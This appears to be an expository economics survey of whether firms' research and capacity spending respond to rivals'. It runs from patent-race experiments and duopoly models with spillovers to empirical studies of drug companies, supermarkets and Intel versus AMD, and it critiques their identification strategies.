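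| Position at the start of the round | Predicted investment | Average in long races | Average in short races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Leader by two or more | 1 | 1.47 (all leaders) | 1.54 (all leaders) |
| Follower by two or more | 0 | 0.84 (all followers) | 0.96 (all followers) |

The order was as predicted, and players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time. But followers gave up much less readily than the theory predicts. At a gap of two points, where the theory predicts they would give up, followers chose the maximum investment 61 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for leaders. At a gap of four, followers invested nothing 53 percent of the time, and at five or more, about 94 percent of their choices matched the prediction. Choices moved closer to the theory in the second half of each session.

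In long races that began with a two-point gap, the excess rivalry cost pairs 20 percent of the most they could have earned together, although the theory predicts no loss. When long races began level, pairs lost 27 percent, less than the predicted 38 percent, partly because one player often pulled ahead and the race became less intense. No player could lose more than about one Canadian dollar in a race, so followers risked little by persisting. A firm that had to pay for a laboratory might give up sooner.

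An earlier experiment was less favourable to the theory. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested the 1987 model of Harris and Vickers, in which luck affects progress. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the races did not come close to monopoly as the gap widened. Level players invested more near the end, as predicted, but investment generally rose with progress, so the increase may have had nothing to do with the rival.

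Kassab and Xie review three other experiments. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) studied races without an end. Players responded less to changes in the game than the theory predicts, which a model allowing for mistakes could largely explain. Silipo (2005) let players cooperate. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate at first but stopped as they neared the finish. Aghion and three co-authors (2018) tested the step-by-step model. Tougher competition raised investment by level players and lowered it by laggards, as the model predicts.

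These results mainly concern position and competition. Kassab and Xie's closest evidence of a response to a rival's spending is that, controlling for the gap in knowledge, players invested about 0.8 points more after a round in which they had received the extra point. They interpret this as encouragement from the spillover. But players received the extra point only if *both* had invested in that round, so the comparison is also partly between players who had just invested and players who had not. Players who tend to invest in every round would produce the same pattern even if they ignored the rival.

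## Spending on research and capacity before firms compete for customers

Most corporate research earns its return by making a product better or cheaper to produce, so the gain depends on how much the firm then sells, whereas the winner of a patent race receives a set reward. Economists study such research spending with two-stage games. Firms first choose how much to invest, then see one another's investments and choose how much to produce or what price to charge. A rival's research therefore affects the return on a firm's own research through the product market, and without spillovers it usually lowers that return.

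### Research that cuts costs

The standard model comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms sell the same product at a price of a − b·Q, where Q is their total output and b is the slope of demand. If a firm does x units of research and its rival does y, the firm's cost of producing each item is

A − x − β·y

A unit of research lowers the firm's own cost per item by one dollar and its rival's by β dollars. The spillover β is 0 if the firm can keep its findings to itself and 1 if its rival benefits in full. Doing x units of research costs γx²/2, so each unit costs more than the last.

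To solve the game, start with the second stage. For given x and y, if each firm chooses its most profitable output given the other's, the firm sells

q = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x + (2β − 1)y]/(3b)

Its margin on each item is then b·q, so it earns b·q² before paying for research. Its profit as the first stage begins is

Π = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x + (2β − 1)y]²/(9b) − γx²/2

Differentiating once with respect to x and once with respect to y gives the cross-partial derivative:

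Πxy = 2(2 − β)(2β − 1)/(9b)

Since 2 − β is always positive, the two firms' research budgets are complements if β is above 0.5 and substitutes if it is below. With b = 1, the cross-partial is −4/9 when β is 0, zero when β is 0.5, and 2/9 when β is 1.

A saving of one dollar per item is worth more to a firm that sells more items. Without spillovers, a rival's research lowers only the rival's costs. The rival produces more, the price falls, and the firm sells less. With b = 1, each unit of the rival's research raises the rival's output by two-thirds of an item and cuts the firm's by a third. The firm then earns its own saving on fewer items, so it has less reason to do research. Spillovers counteract this, because the rival's findings also lower the firm's costs and lead it to sell more. When β is 0.5, the two effects on the firm's output cancel out.

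Suppose the price is 120 − Q, an item costs 57 to make before any research, and γ is 2. Each firm would earn 441 if neither did research.

| Spillover β | Slope of best response | Research by each firm | Profit of each | Research by each if they decide jointly | Profit of each if they decide jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | 18 | 405 | 7.9 | 496 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 14 | 588 | 14 | 588 |
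| 1 | 0.13 | 9 | 648 | 25.2 | 794 |

Separate firms do the most research in the top row, where their budgets are substitutes, and the least in the bottom row, where they are complements. In the top row, both firms would be better off if neither did research. If only one does, it earns 794 and its rival earns 159, so research raises a firm's profit by 353 if the rival does none and by 246 if the rival does it too. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm's research reduces the return on the other's. Buccella, Fanti and Gori (2021), in *The R&D investment decision game with product differentiation*, credit Bacchiega and co-authors with finding this dilemma at low spillovers, and show that it disappears if the firms' products are different enough.

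The effect of the rival's research on the firm's profit also has the sign of 2β − 1, so the rival's research harms the firm exactly when it lowers the firm's marginal return. In Doraszelski's patent race, by contrast, a rival's effort raised the return on the firm's own effort exactly when it harmed the firm.

The last two columns of the table describe firms that plan their research together but still compete for customers. Each firm then takes into account how its research affects the other's profit. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin found that joint planning raises both research and output if β is above 0.5 and lowers both if it is below. They also found that society would benefit from more research than firms do under any of these arrangements. Even in the top row, where both firms would earn more if both spent less, the best amount for firms and customers together would be 21 per firm. In an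 erratum (1990), they corrected their ranking for weak spillovers (0.4 or less), where separate research comes closest to the best amount. They added that spillovers are probably larger for generic research than for the development of a specific product.

### Different products, shared knowledge and scarce inputs

Few rivals sell identical products. Grebel and Nesta (2020), in *Competition and private R&D investment*, add a degree of substitution, σ, which is 1 for identical products, 0 for unrelated ones, and negative for products that customers use together. With two firms, their model gives

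Πxy = 2(2 − βσ)(2β − σ)/[b(4 − σ²)²]

The firms' research budgets are complements if 2β is greater than σ, where β measures spillovers and σ measures how substitutable the products are. (One sentence in the article reverses this inequality, but its equations imply this version.) If β is 0.3, budgets are substitutes when the products are identical and complements when σ is 0.4. For products that customers use together, budgets are complements even without spillovers, because one firm's lower price increases the other's sales.

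Complementarity between close competitors can keep both budgets low. Grebel and Nesta explain that when products are similar and spillovers are strong, each firm gains by relying on the other's research, as in the bottom row of the table.

In these models a rival's findings lower a firm's costs but do not make its own researchers more productive. Chalioti (2019), in *Spillover feedback loops and strategic complements in R&D*, studies industries where they do both, because each discovery builds on earlier ones. In electronics, for example, Intel has cited a Microsoft patent in one of its own, which a later Microsoft patent then cited. A firm whose findings reach a rival may get them back in improved form. If budgets are complements in such an industry, firms do more research when more of their findings leak to rivals, and a firm may even choose to disclose what it knows.

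A rival's spending can also raise a firm's costs. Grebel and Nesta represent this with a negative β, and their main example is research that increases the demand for skilled workers, which raises wages for every firm. If β is −0.2 in the numerical example, the slope of the best response is −0.74 instead of −0.40, so the firms' budgets are stronger substitutes. Each firm does 19.1 units of research, slightly more than the 18 it would do if skilled workers were not scarce, because its research now also raises its rival's costs. Each firm's profit falls from 405 to 315.

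When firms invest in a scarce input, dollar spending can be a misleading measure of how much they buy. Suppose a rival's orders raise the price of a machine from $1 million to $1.5 million, and a firm therefore buys 8 machines instead of 10. Its spending rises from $10 million to $12 million even though it buys fewer machines. A shortage of chips or electrical power could have this effect.

Firms may also buy scarce inputs to keep them out of use. Large British petrol companies, for instance, bought filling stations and filled the underground tanks with concrete. *Competition for Scarce Resources* (Eső, Nocke and White, 2007) models firms that divide a limited amount of capacity among themselves and then compete for customers. If capacity is very scarce, each firm gets an equal share. If it is more plentiful, one firm buys far more than it uses, which keeps the price of the product high,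 while the others stay small. The smaller firms may gain from the higher price, so they have no reason to match the large firm's purchases. Near the threshold between the two cases, extra capacity can reduce total output because it makes hoarding worthwhile.

### What determines the sign more generally

Linear demand makes these models easy to solve, but it also hides some of what determines the sign. Schmutzler (2013), in *Competition and investment*, writes a firm's profit before research costs, G, as its margin M times its output Q. Let the subscript i stand for a small improvement in the firm's own efficiency and j for one in its rival's. Without spillovers, the cross-partial is

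Gij = Qi·Mj + Mi·Qj + M·Qij + Q·Mij

The first term is negative because a more efficient rival lowers the margin on the extra items that the firm's research would help it sell. The second is negative because the rival also leaves the firm with fewer items on which to earn a wider margin. The last two terms, which are zero in linear models, measure whether the rival's efficiency changes how strongly the firm's own efficiency affects its output and margin. Without spillovers, budgets can be complements only if the sum of these two terms is positive and outweighs the first two.

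With a spillover of β, the cross-partial becomes

Πxy = (1 + β²)·Gij + β·(Gii + Gjj)

(Schmutzler's published formula omits one factor of β. The version here gives exactly d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's result when applied to their model.) Gii is positive if a firm that has already cut its costs gains more from the next saving, since it sells more. A rival's findings can therefore raise the return on the firm's own research. Gjj is positive if findings that leak to a rival do less damage when the rival is already efficient.

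Whether research budgets are complements also depends on how firms compete. If firms set prices instead of outputs and demand is linear, the spillover β must exceed σ/(2 − σ²) for the budgets to be complements. With σ at 0.8, that threshold is 0.59, compared with 0.4 when firms choose outputs. In Hotelling's model, where two firms divide a fixed number of customers according to the difference in their prices, Schmutzler finds that research budgets are substitutes at any spillover below 1. Profit there depends only on the gap between the firms' costs, which a shared discovery doesn't change. At a spillover of 1, research cannot change the gap, so the cross-partial is zero.

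### Investing to change a rival's later choice

An investment can influence a rival's later decisions only if the rival can see it, as Schmutzler (2010) points out in *The relation between competition and innovation*. Suppose there are no spillovers in the numerical example. If the firms keep their research secret, each does 12.6 units, the amount that minimises its total costs at the output it sells. If the research is visible, it also leads the rival to produce less. Cutting the cost per item by a dollar is then worth $1.33 for each item the firm sells, and each firm does 18 units. Its research bill rises from 159 to 324, and its profit falls from 476 to 405. Each firm overspends to discourage the other from producing, although neither responds to the other's research by doing more of its own.

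Capacity can serve the same purpose. Kreps and Scheinkman, in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, proved that if firms first choose how much to produce and then compete on price, the result is the same as if they had chosen outputs and let the market set the price. Suppose the price is again 120 − Q and each unit of output, including the plant, costs 30. Two firms that build at the same time each build 30 units of capacity and earn 900. If one builds first, it earns more by building 45, but only because its rival then builds 22.5 instead of 30. The first firm earns 1,012.5 and its rival earns 506.

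The first firm must also be unable to reduce its plant later. Once its rival had settled on 22.5, the first firm would prefer a smaller plant of 33.75. A rival that expected the first firm to sell part of its plant would build more from the start.

Whether a firm should overspend or hold back depends on how its investment changes its later behaviour and how its rival will respond. Fudenberg and Tirole (1984) set out the cases in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*. The table applies to a firm that expects its rival to stay in the market.

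| | Later choices are substitutes, as outputs usually are | Later choices are complements, as prices usually are |
|---|---|---|
| Investment makes the firm compete harder | Overspend ("top dog") | Hold back ("puppy dog") |
| Investment makes the firm compete less hard | Hold back ("lean and hungry") | Overspend ("fat cat") |

In the top right-hand case, Bulow and colleagues found that firms underinvest. Suppose a firm sells 120 − 2p + r items, where p is its price and r is its rival's. If research cuts its cost per item by a dollar, the firm lowers its price by 53 cents, and its rival responds by lowering its own by 13 cents. The rival's cut takes away about 7 percent of the firm's gain, so the firm does slightly less research than it would if the rival's price were fixed.

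In this example, prices are complements but research budgets are substitutes. A more efficient rival charges less and takes customers, so the firm sells fewer units and gains less from cutting its own unit cost. Evidence that competitors match each other's prices therefore does not imply that they match each other's investments.

The "fat cat" case can arise with advertising. A firm that has already secured many loyal customers has less reason to cut its price, so its rival can charge more too. Rasmusen (2001) notes that this argument assumes the rival's later advertising cannot reach those customers, an assumption that Fudenberg and Tirole's article does not state.

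A firm that wants to keep a rival out of the market tries to make entry unprofitable. It therefore overspends on anything that will make it compete harder, whether the firms' later choices are complements or substitutes.

### Spending that grows with the market

The economist John Sutton used two-stage games to explain why some large markets have only a few big firms. Ellickson (2000) sets out the theory in *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry*. If entering a market requires only a fixed outlay, such as the cost of one plant, a larger market attracts more firms and each firm's share shrinks. If firms can win customers by spending on quality or advertising, a larger market leads each firm to spend more. Sutton called these outlays endogenous sunk costs, because competition determines their size and firms cannot recover them. They rise with market size,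 so the number of firms that can afford them stays small.

This escalation looks like a race, but firms need not be responding to one another. Suppose that customers spend a total of S on two firms' products and choose whichever offers more quality per dollar. If the firms' qualities are u and v, the first firm earns S·u²/(u + v)² before paying for its quality. If a quality of u costs u², its best response is

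R(v) = (S·v)^(1/3) − v

When the market is worth $800 million, each firm chooses a quality of 10 and spends $100 million on it. If the market doubles, each spends $200 million. If its rival had stayed at a quality of 10, a firm would have spent $231 million. The larger market causes the increase in spending, and the firms' responses to each other reduce it from $131 million to $100 million per firm.

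Ellickson shows that quality choices are strategic substitutes in Sutton's model, as they are in this example when qualities are equal. They become complements if quality and price are no longer proportional, so that a better product is not equivalent to a cheaper one. Complementarity contributes to the escalation only in that case. Its contribution is the amount by which each firm's spending in the larger market exceeds what it would have spent there if its rivals had not raised their spending.

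A market with a few big spenders is consistent with both versions. In Ellickson's data on American cities, the four largest supermarket companies had at least about 30 percent of sales however large the market was, while the minimum for small grocery stores fell below 10 percent. In *Does Sutton Apply to Supermarkets?*, a later study of 51 regional markets, Ellickson found that four to six companies took most of the sales whatever the market's size. *Supermarkets as a Natural Oligopoly* adds that quality rose with market size while the number of high-quality companies stayed the same. None of these patterns shows how one company responds to another's spending.

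Ellickson used store size as a proxy for supermarket quality, since larger stores carry more products. He found that supermarkets built larger stores when nearby rivals had larger ones. Local demand could explain this by making every store in an area larger, so he predicted the size of rivals' local stores from the size of their stores in other markets. The result supports complementarity, provided that nothing else, such as a regional change in shopping habits, affected store sizes in several markets at once.

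## Measuring how research budgets respond to rivals'

Ellickson had to allow for the possibility that neighboring supermarkets were all large because of local demand, not because they were responding to each other. The same problem is greater with research budgets, because a new technology often becomes available to every firm in a field at about the same time.

Suppose two identical drug companies gain access to a new laboratory technique, and their budgets rise and fall together with the opportunities it brings. An economist who runs a regression, fitting the straight line that best predicts one budget from the other, finds that an extra dollar from one company goes with an extra dollar from the other. In the worked example, a change in A that both firms share produces this result whether s is 0 or −1, although a firm's true response to an extra dollar from its rival is zero when s is 0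 and a cut of 50 cents when s is −1.

Real budgets also change for reasons specific to each company. If s is 0 and shared opportunities account for half of the variation in each budget, the regression gives a slope of 0.5. This is also the true slope of the best response when s is 1, so a researcher could easily conclude that two companies are raising their budgets in response to each other when they are ignoring each other.

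This is again the reflection problem, which the economist Charles Manski named for its resemblance to watching a person and their mirror image move together without knowing which one causes the movement. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2007) point out in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* that new research opportunities may also make all the firms in an area more productive, and that a statistical test may wrongly attribute this gain to the firms' effect on one another.

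Regressing one firm's budget on its rival's can mislead even when no shared cause affects both, because each firm responds to the other and the data contain both responses. Suppose both firms' best responses have slope m, and the outside shocks to their budgets are independent and equally large. The regression slope is then 2m/(1 + m²), which is 0.8 when the true slope is 0.5 and 0.33 when it is 0.17. The regression gets the sign right but makes a weak response look about twice as strong as it is.

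### What an instrument has to do

An instrumental variable is a source of change in rivals' spending that affects a firm's own budget only through that spending. It must change the rivals' budgets noticeably.

In the worked example, a rise in A for only one firm meets both requirements. Dividing the change in its rival's budget by the change in its own then gives the true slope, which is 0.5 when s is 1, zero when s is 0 and −0.5 when s is −1. If A rises for both firms, the same division gives 1 for all three values of s.

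Tax credits can help measure how firms respond to rivals' research spending because they lower research costs more for some firms than for others. American states offer different research credits and have introduced them at different times. The value of the federal credit has depended on a firm's own spending history, so two competitors can face different costs for the same project. When a state makes its credit more generous, research becomes cheaper for companies with laboratories there but not for a competitor elsewhere. If those companies spend $100 million more as a result and the competitor then spends $10 million more, the estimated response is 10 cents per dollar.

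Using state research tax credits to estimate how a firm responds to its rivals' research spending can fail in several ways. The firm may have laboratories in the same state as its rivals, so the researcher also has to account for the firm's own tax treatment. A state may introduce a credit because a local industry is already booming, and the boom could then explain both the firm's budget and its rivals' budgets. Rivals might also use the extra cash from the credit to cut prices or hire away the firm's scientists, and the firm would then be responding to that rather than to their research. And if the credit barely changes rivals' research spending, small chance correlations in the data can dominate the estimate.

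### Inside ten drug companies

Another approach is to measure the shared opportunities directly and see how much of the common movement they explain. *Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) does this for pharmaceuticals, an industry often cited as a prime example of racing. Ten major companies provided more than 17 years of internal records on the spending and results of individual research programmes. The study covers drug discovery (the search for promising compounds) but not the clinical development that follows, where competition may work differently.

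Most studies use each company's total research budget, which can hide the responses the theory describes. A company that moves $50 million from heart drugs to cancer drugs because a rival has done the same is responding strongly, but its total does not change. Two companies' totals can also rise together because one expanded its work on heart drugs and the other its work on cancer drugs. Cockburn and Henderson argue that company totals cannot test models of single research races without very strong assumptions. Programme records let them compare rivals' spending within each of many kinds of drug.

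Cockburn and Henderson found only a very weak correlation between companies' spending on a given type of research, and it disappeared when they controlled for technological opportunity. They then looked at changes in spending, in case companies responded to one another mainly when something upset the usual pattern. Unlike earlier studies of such changes, they found no correlation at the programme level, either in the changes themselves or in a separate measure of "news" about investment. The company's identity and its past spending on a programme did help to predict its current spending there. They attribute this to lasting differences between companies and to the cost of expanding or shrinking a research effort quickly.

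These findings are evidence against the idea that each company simply matches its rivals' spending, but they are weaker evidence against races in general. In Tullock's contest, two equal firms together spend half the prize, yet neither has a reason to respond to a small change by the other. A true slope of 0.17, as in Doraszelski's winner-take-all race, would also be hard to detect in noisy data from ten companies. If some companies are leaders and others followers, positive and negative responses could cancel out. And because research budgets change slowly, a response spread over several years would barely show in yearly changes. Cockburn and Henderson say that their results cannot rule out strategic behaviour, since in theory it can produce many different patterns. They conclude only that models of the most wasteful races probably describe the industry poorly.

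Cockburn and Henderson also found that companies' research was more productive when their rivals were getting good results. If the first company to make a discovery takes the whole reward, the opposite should happen, because each success leaves less for the others to find. They interpret the finding as evidence of extensive spillovers. It may well be, but a scientific advance that made a whole class of drugs easier to find would also have improved every company's results at once.

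Even if the spillovers are real, they do not show how companies change their spending, because a company that can use its rivals' findings may do less research of its own.

### Separating rivals from firms with similar technology

Firms that compete for customers often also use similar technology, so a single estimate can mix the effects of business stealing and spillovers. Bloom and colleagues separated the two by finding firms that are close in technology but not in product market, or the reverse. In their data, IBM, Apple, Motorola and Intel all had similar patents, but only IBM and Apple competed in personal computers, and only Motorola and Intel competed in semiconductors.

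Their model has two stages. A firm's research produces knowledge, and the firm then competes for customers. Write k for the firm's knowledge, which depends on its own research x and on the research z of firms with similar technology. Its profit before paying for research, Π, depends on k and on K, the knowledge of its rival in the product market. The firm spends until one more dollar of research earns exactly one dollar:

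Πk · kx = 1

Πk is the profit from one more unit of knowledge, and kx is the knowledge that one more dollar buys. More research by the rival raises K but does not change kx, so the change in the firm's marginal return has the same sign as ΠkK. This cross-partial derivative for knowledge can be positive or negative.

More research by firms with similar technology changes the marginal return by

Πk · kxz + Πkk · kx · kz

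The first term is positive if their findings make the firm's own researchers more productive. The second is negative if each further unit of knowledge adds less profit than the last, because the firm already has some knowledge it did not pay for. In the extreme case where the findings replace the firm's own work, k = x + z, and the firm cuts its research by a dollar for every dollar the others spend, even though their spending makes it better off.

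The model makes a different prediction for each thing the researchers could measure.

| Outcome for the firm | More research by firms with similar technology | More research by rivals for its customers |
|---|---|---|
| Stock-market value | Rises | Falls |
| Patents, for a given amount of its own research | Rise | No change |
| Productivity, for a given amount of its own research | Rises | No change |
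| Its own research | Rises or falls | Rises if research budgets are complements, falls if they are substitutes |

The right-hand column separates the harm that rivals' research does to a firm from the firm's response to it. Researchers can detect business stealing only from the firm's market value, and can tell whether budgets are complements only from how much the firm itself spends on research.

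Bloom and colleagues note an exception to the predictions for patents. If filing a patent is costly and rivals' research raises the marginal value of a firm's knowledge, the firm will patent more of what it already knows. They found some sign of this in their data. A higher patent count can therefore reflect a change in filing habits as well as new knowledge.

The researchers applied the model to 715 American firms, using accounts for 1980 to 2001 and nearly three million patents. They measured closeness in technology by comparing how two firms' patents were spread across 426 classes. The score is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the firms have no class in common. A firm with all its patents in one class and another with half its patents there and half in a second class would score 0.71. They measured closeness in product markets the same way, using the firms' sales in different industries.

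Each firm then has two totals for other firms' research, one weighted by closeness in technology and the other by closeness in product markets. If a company with accumulated research worth $10 billion has a closeness score with the firm of 0.71 in technology and 0.1 in products, it adds $7.1 billion to the firm's technology total and $1 billion to its rivalry total. Two firms in the same industry can therefore face different amounts of rival research. Earlier studies could not show this because they used a single total for the whole industry.

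Bloom and colleagues found that spillovers and business stealing were both large, with spillovers the larger of the two. They also report what they call weaker evidence that research by product-market rivals is, on average, a strategic complement. In this 2007 version, they dealt with the reflection problem mainly by controlling for permanent differences between firms and for demand in each industry. These controls cannot fully remove the effect of a new opportunity that reaches two close rivals in the same year but misses the rest of their industry. It would make the two rivals' research look complementary even if neither was responding to the other.

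They also write that most models of patent races assume complementarity, and they cite Loury's as an example. In Loury's model, though, the budgets of equal firms are substitutes. Lee and Wilde's model predicts a positive estimate, but a negative one would not have ruled out a race.

The version published in *Econometrica* in 2013 added instruments based on changes in federal and state tax incentives for research, but the case for complements did not become stronger. Grebel and Nesta call it striking that the relationship between a firm's research and a product-market rival's is ambiguous in the 2013 article.

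The 2013 article is better known for its estimates of the return to research, which are 55 percent for society and 21 percent for the firm that does the research. The gap arises because spillovers benefit other firms by more than business stealing costs them, and it suggests that firms do too little research from society's point of view. These estimates do not show how firms respond to one another's budgets, because they measure returns at the level of spending that firms had actually chosen. The response depends on how the private return *changes* when a rival spends more. Budgets are complements if extra spending by rivals would raise the private return from 21 percent to, say, 22, and substitutes if it would lower the return to 20. The estimates would be 55 and 21 percent in either case.

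### Estimates for different kinds of rivals

The average response to rivals' research spending could be close to zero because some firms raise their own spending while others cut it. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, and in Grebel and Nesta's version of it, the direction of a firm's response depends on how strong spillovers are compared with product rivalry. Grebel and Nesta tested this by sorting pairs of large manufacturing and technology companies into four groups and estimating the response separately for each group.

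Their data cover 308 companies from 1979 to 2005, with average research spending of $688 million a year in 2005 dollars. They used the years before 1990 only to measure how much each company usually spent, so that lasting differences between companies would not distort the results. They measured spillovers by comparing companies' patents across 120 technologies. They measured product rivalry by whether companies' sales in the same lines of business grew at the same time and, separately, by how far the companies' lines of business overlapped.

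The table gives the percentage change in a company's research when the average rival's research rises by 1 percent. "Similar" and "different" technology mean that spillovers are strong or weak, respectively, compared with product rivalry.

| Type of pair | Predicted relationship | Estimate using sales growth | Estimate using overlap in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing products, similar technology | Complements | 0.12 | 0.39 |
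| Products used together, similar technology | Complements | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Products used together, different technology | Substitutes | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| Competing products, different technology | Substitutes | −0.05 | −0.03 |

All the signs match the prediction, and they stayed the same both when Grebel and Nesta divided research spending by company size and when they assigned each pair to a single group for the whole period. The negative estimates are less certain than the positive ones. In the table's third column, their standard errors are 0.043 and 0.035. Grebel and Nesta count both estimates as significant using one-sided tests, the second only at the 10 percent level. Neither would be significant at the 5 percent level in the more common two-sided test. The evidence for substitutes is clearer when each pair stays in one group, where the estimates are −0.09 and −0.21.

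Even the positive responses are modest. Suppose better prospects would lead every company to raise its research spending by 10 percent if its rivals' spending stayed the same. If each company also responds to a 1 percent rise in its average rival's spending by raising its own by 0.12 percent, each would end up spending 11.4 percent more. A company's finances mattered more. A 1 percent rise in its cash flow relative to its short-term debts went with a rise of 0.36 to 0.40 percent in research spending. Grebel and Nesta accept that companies' own characteristics explain more of their research spending than their rivals' budgets do.

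The instruments behind these estimates do little to rule out a shared cause. Grebel and Nesta predicted rivals' average research partly from its own past values and partly from the average research of the other companies in the company's main line of business. A technology that opened to that whole line of business would raise this average and also directly raise the company's own budget, which would violate the second requirement for an instrument. For the two groups with negative estimates, Grebel and Nesta used only the line-of-business average, to satisfy a statistical test of whether the instruments are valid. The test checks whether different instruments agree, so it can miss a flaw that they all share.

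Another set of results makes a shared cause more plausible. Grebel and Nesta also divided the pairs into 25 cells by their spillover and rivalry scores and ran a regression without instruments in each. The estimate is positive in all ten cells where the companies' technology is clearly similar and negative in all five where it is most different, however strongly the companies compete. Where technology is neither similar nor different, the theory predicts that research budgets are complements if customers use the companies' products together, but both estimates for that case are slightly negative. The sign therefore follows similarity in technology much more closely than product rivalry.

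Shared opportunities would produce much the same pattern, because companies with similar patents gain from the same discoveries and their budgets would rise together even if they ignored one another. The negative estimates might have a similar cause. The regressions remove whatever all companies in a group have in common in a given year, so if some fields expand faster than average, budgets in other fields will tend to fall relative to the average.

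The estimate also hardly changed when Grebel and Nesta replaced the average rival's research spending with that of a rival near the bottom or top of the range. For close competitors with similar technology, it stayed between 0.121 and 0.126. They treat this as a sign that the result is robust. But a company responding to its rivals would probably care more about the big spenders than the small ones, while a shared cause would move all the companies' spending together.

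The measures of rivalry raise further doubts. Grebel and Nesta prefer the one based on sales growth, which treats two companies as selling complementary products if their sales in the same lines of business grow together. Two direct competitors in an expanding market would also fit that description. By this measure, pairs of companies in the same industry are on average no closer rivals than pairs in different industries (−0.25 compared with −0.24, where a higher score means more rivalry). Examples of fierce rivals include Litton Industries, which the data list under shipbuilding, and Ashland, a chemicals company. The measure based on overlapping sales is easier to defend, but the two measures are almost uncorrelated (−0.023). They therefore group the companies quite differently, so it is surprising that both confirm the theory.

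A low spillover score is also hard to interpret. In the model, a negative spillover mainly represents competition over skilled workers, but a low score in the data means that the two companies patent in different fields, which makes them the least likely to want the same specialists.

### Inferring the sign from profits and share prices

These studies all try to measure how a firm's spending changes after its rivals change theirs. Sundaram, John and John (1996), in *An empirical analysis of strategic competition and firm values*, instead tried to estimate the cross-partial derivative from firms' accounts, and then examined how the stock market responded to announcements about research spending.

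The competitive strategy measure takes the change in a firm's profit per dollar of change in its sales, a rough stand-in for the marginal return, and correlates it with the change in its rivals' sales. The firms' choices count as strategic complements if the correlation is positive, meaning the firm earns more on each extra dollar of sales when its rivals are selling more, and as strategic substitutes if it is negative.

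Sundaram and colleagues studied American firms from 1985 to 1991 and found that announcing an increase in research spending raised a firm's share price, but that the price responded less favourably the higher the measure of strategic complementarity was. They suggest that investors expect rivals to cut back when choices are substitutes, which makes the announcement good news, and to compete harder when choices are complements, which makes it worth little or nothing. This agrees with the theory that a firm gains from visibly committing to an investment when its rival responds by doing less.

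The measure is convenient because it needs only published accounts, but a shared change in demand can easily give it the wrong sign. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of A − Q, where Q is their total output, and each item costs 30 to make. Their outputs are substitutes, since each firm would produce less if the other produced more. If A rises from 60 to 66 and then to 78, each firm's output goes from 10 to 12 to 16, its sales revenue from 400 to 504 to 736, and its profit from 100 to 144 to 256. Each firm earns an extra 42 cents per dollar of added sales in the first step and 48 cents in the second. Because its rival's sales also grow faster in the second step, the measure would classify their outputs as complements.

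The measure also captures competition in sales, and competition in research can have the opposite sign, as it does in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model when spillovers are strong. If a firm's sales barely change in a year but its profit changes for an unrelated reason, such as a lawsuit, the ratio of profit change to sales change becomes very large and can distort the correlation.

Sundaram and colleagues reported that competitors' share prices moved more closely with the announcing firm's when the measure was high. But an announcement can also inform investors about a whole industry's prospects, and firms whose profits depend on the same demand are likely to have both a high measure and share prices that move together. Share prices also reflect a firm's expected total profit, so a competitor's price may fall sharply on news of a rival's research because investors expect the competitor to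 lose customers, whether it responds by spending more, spending less, or not at all.

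## Evidence from single industries and from capital spending

In the structural method, economists use what they know about a single industry's customers, costs and technology to estimate how much a firm would have spent if its rival had been weaker or absent.

Researchers start with a model of how much customers will pay for a better product, what it costs to make, and how likely a given amount of research is to improve it. They choose the numbers in the model so that its prices, market shares and spending match the real ones as closely as possible. These numbers also determine the value of being ahead, which is the extra profit a leader can expect from then on. The researchers then remove or weaken a rival in the model and recalculate what the other firm would do.

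Structural studies depend more heavily on assumptions than instrumental-variable studies do, because they do not require a real change in rivals' spending. Most assume that firms foresee the consequences of their choices and that the industry is in the equilibrium the researcher has computed. The assumed formula for demand can also determine the sign of the effect before anyone looks at the data. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, for example, research budgets are strategic substitutes when there are no spillovers, whatever parameter values the researcher chooses.

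Removing a rival also changes more than its research budget. It ends price competition, which affects what a better product is worth.

### Intel without AMD

Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, studied the two companies that sold 95 percent of the processors in personal computers, using data from 1993 to 2004. In their model, each firm tries every quarter to make its processor 20 percent faster. If it spends x million dollars, its chance of success is

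a·x/(1 + a·x)

where a measures how productive its research is. The estimate is 0.001 for Intel and 0.0019 for AMD, and it is higher for a firm that has fallen behind, because that firm can learn from the leader. At Intel's level, $1 billion buys a 50 percent chance and $2 billion a 67 percent chance.

| | Intel and AMD | Intel alone | Two firms like Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters in which the best processor improves | 59.9% | 62.4% | 50.1% |
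| Average price | $194 | $297 | $147 |
| Investment per firm, $ million a quarter | 830 | 1,672 | 652 |

Without AMD, the best processor would improve 4.2 percent more often, but consumers would be $12 billion a year worse off because prices would be about 50 percent higher. Intel would still have a reason to innovate because processors last for years. In 2004, 82 percent of computer purchases were replacements, so a monopolist would have to offer something better than the chips it had already sold, and it could charge more for the improvement.

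The article describes the investment figures as industry totals, but those for the two-firm case appear to be averages per firm. Even if Intel accounted for the entire $830 million a quarter, the formula would give it a 45 percent chance of success, whereas in the model it succeeds about 60 percent of the time. The higher rate implies that Intel spends roughly $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion a quarter. AMD's absence would therefore raise Intel's budget by 10 to 20 percent, not double it.

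AMD's presence thus lowers Intel's profit and, on balance, its spending. Intel would spend even less, $652 million a quarter, against a stronger rival identical to itself. Goettler and Gordon attribute the slower innovation in that case to intense price competition.

Another simulation keeps AMD in the market but prevents it from reaching some customers. AMD had accused Intel of shutting it out of much of the market, and Intel settled the claims for $1.25 billion in 2009. In the model, innovation is fastest when half of all customers are out of AMD's reach, and consumers do best when 40 percent are.

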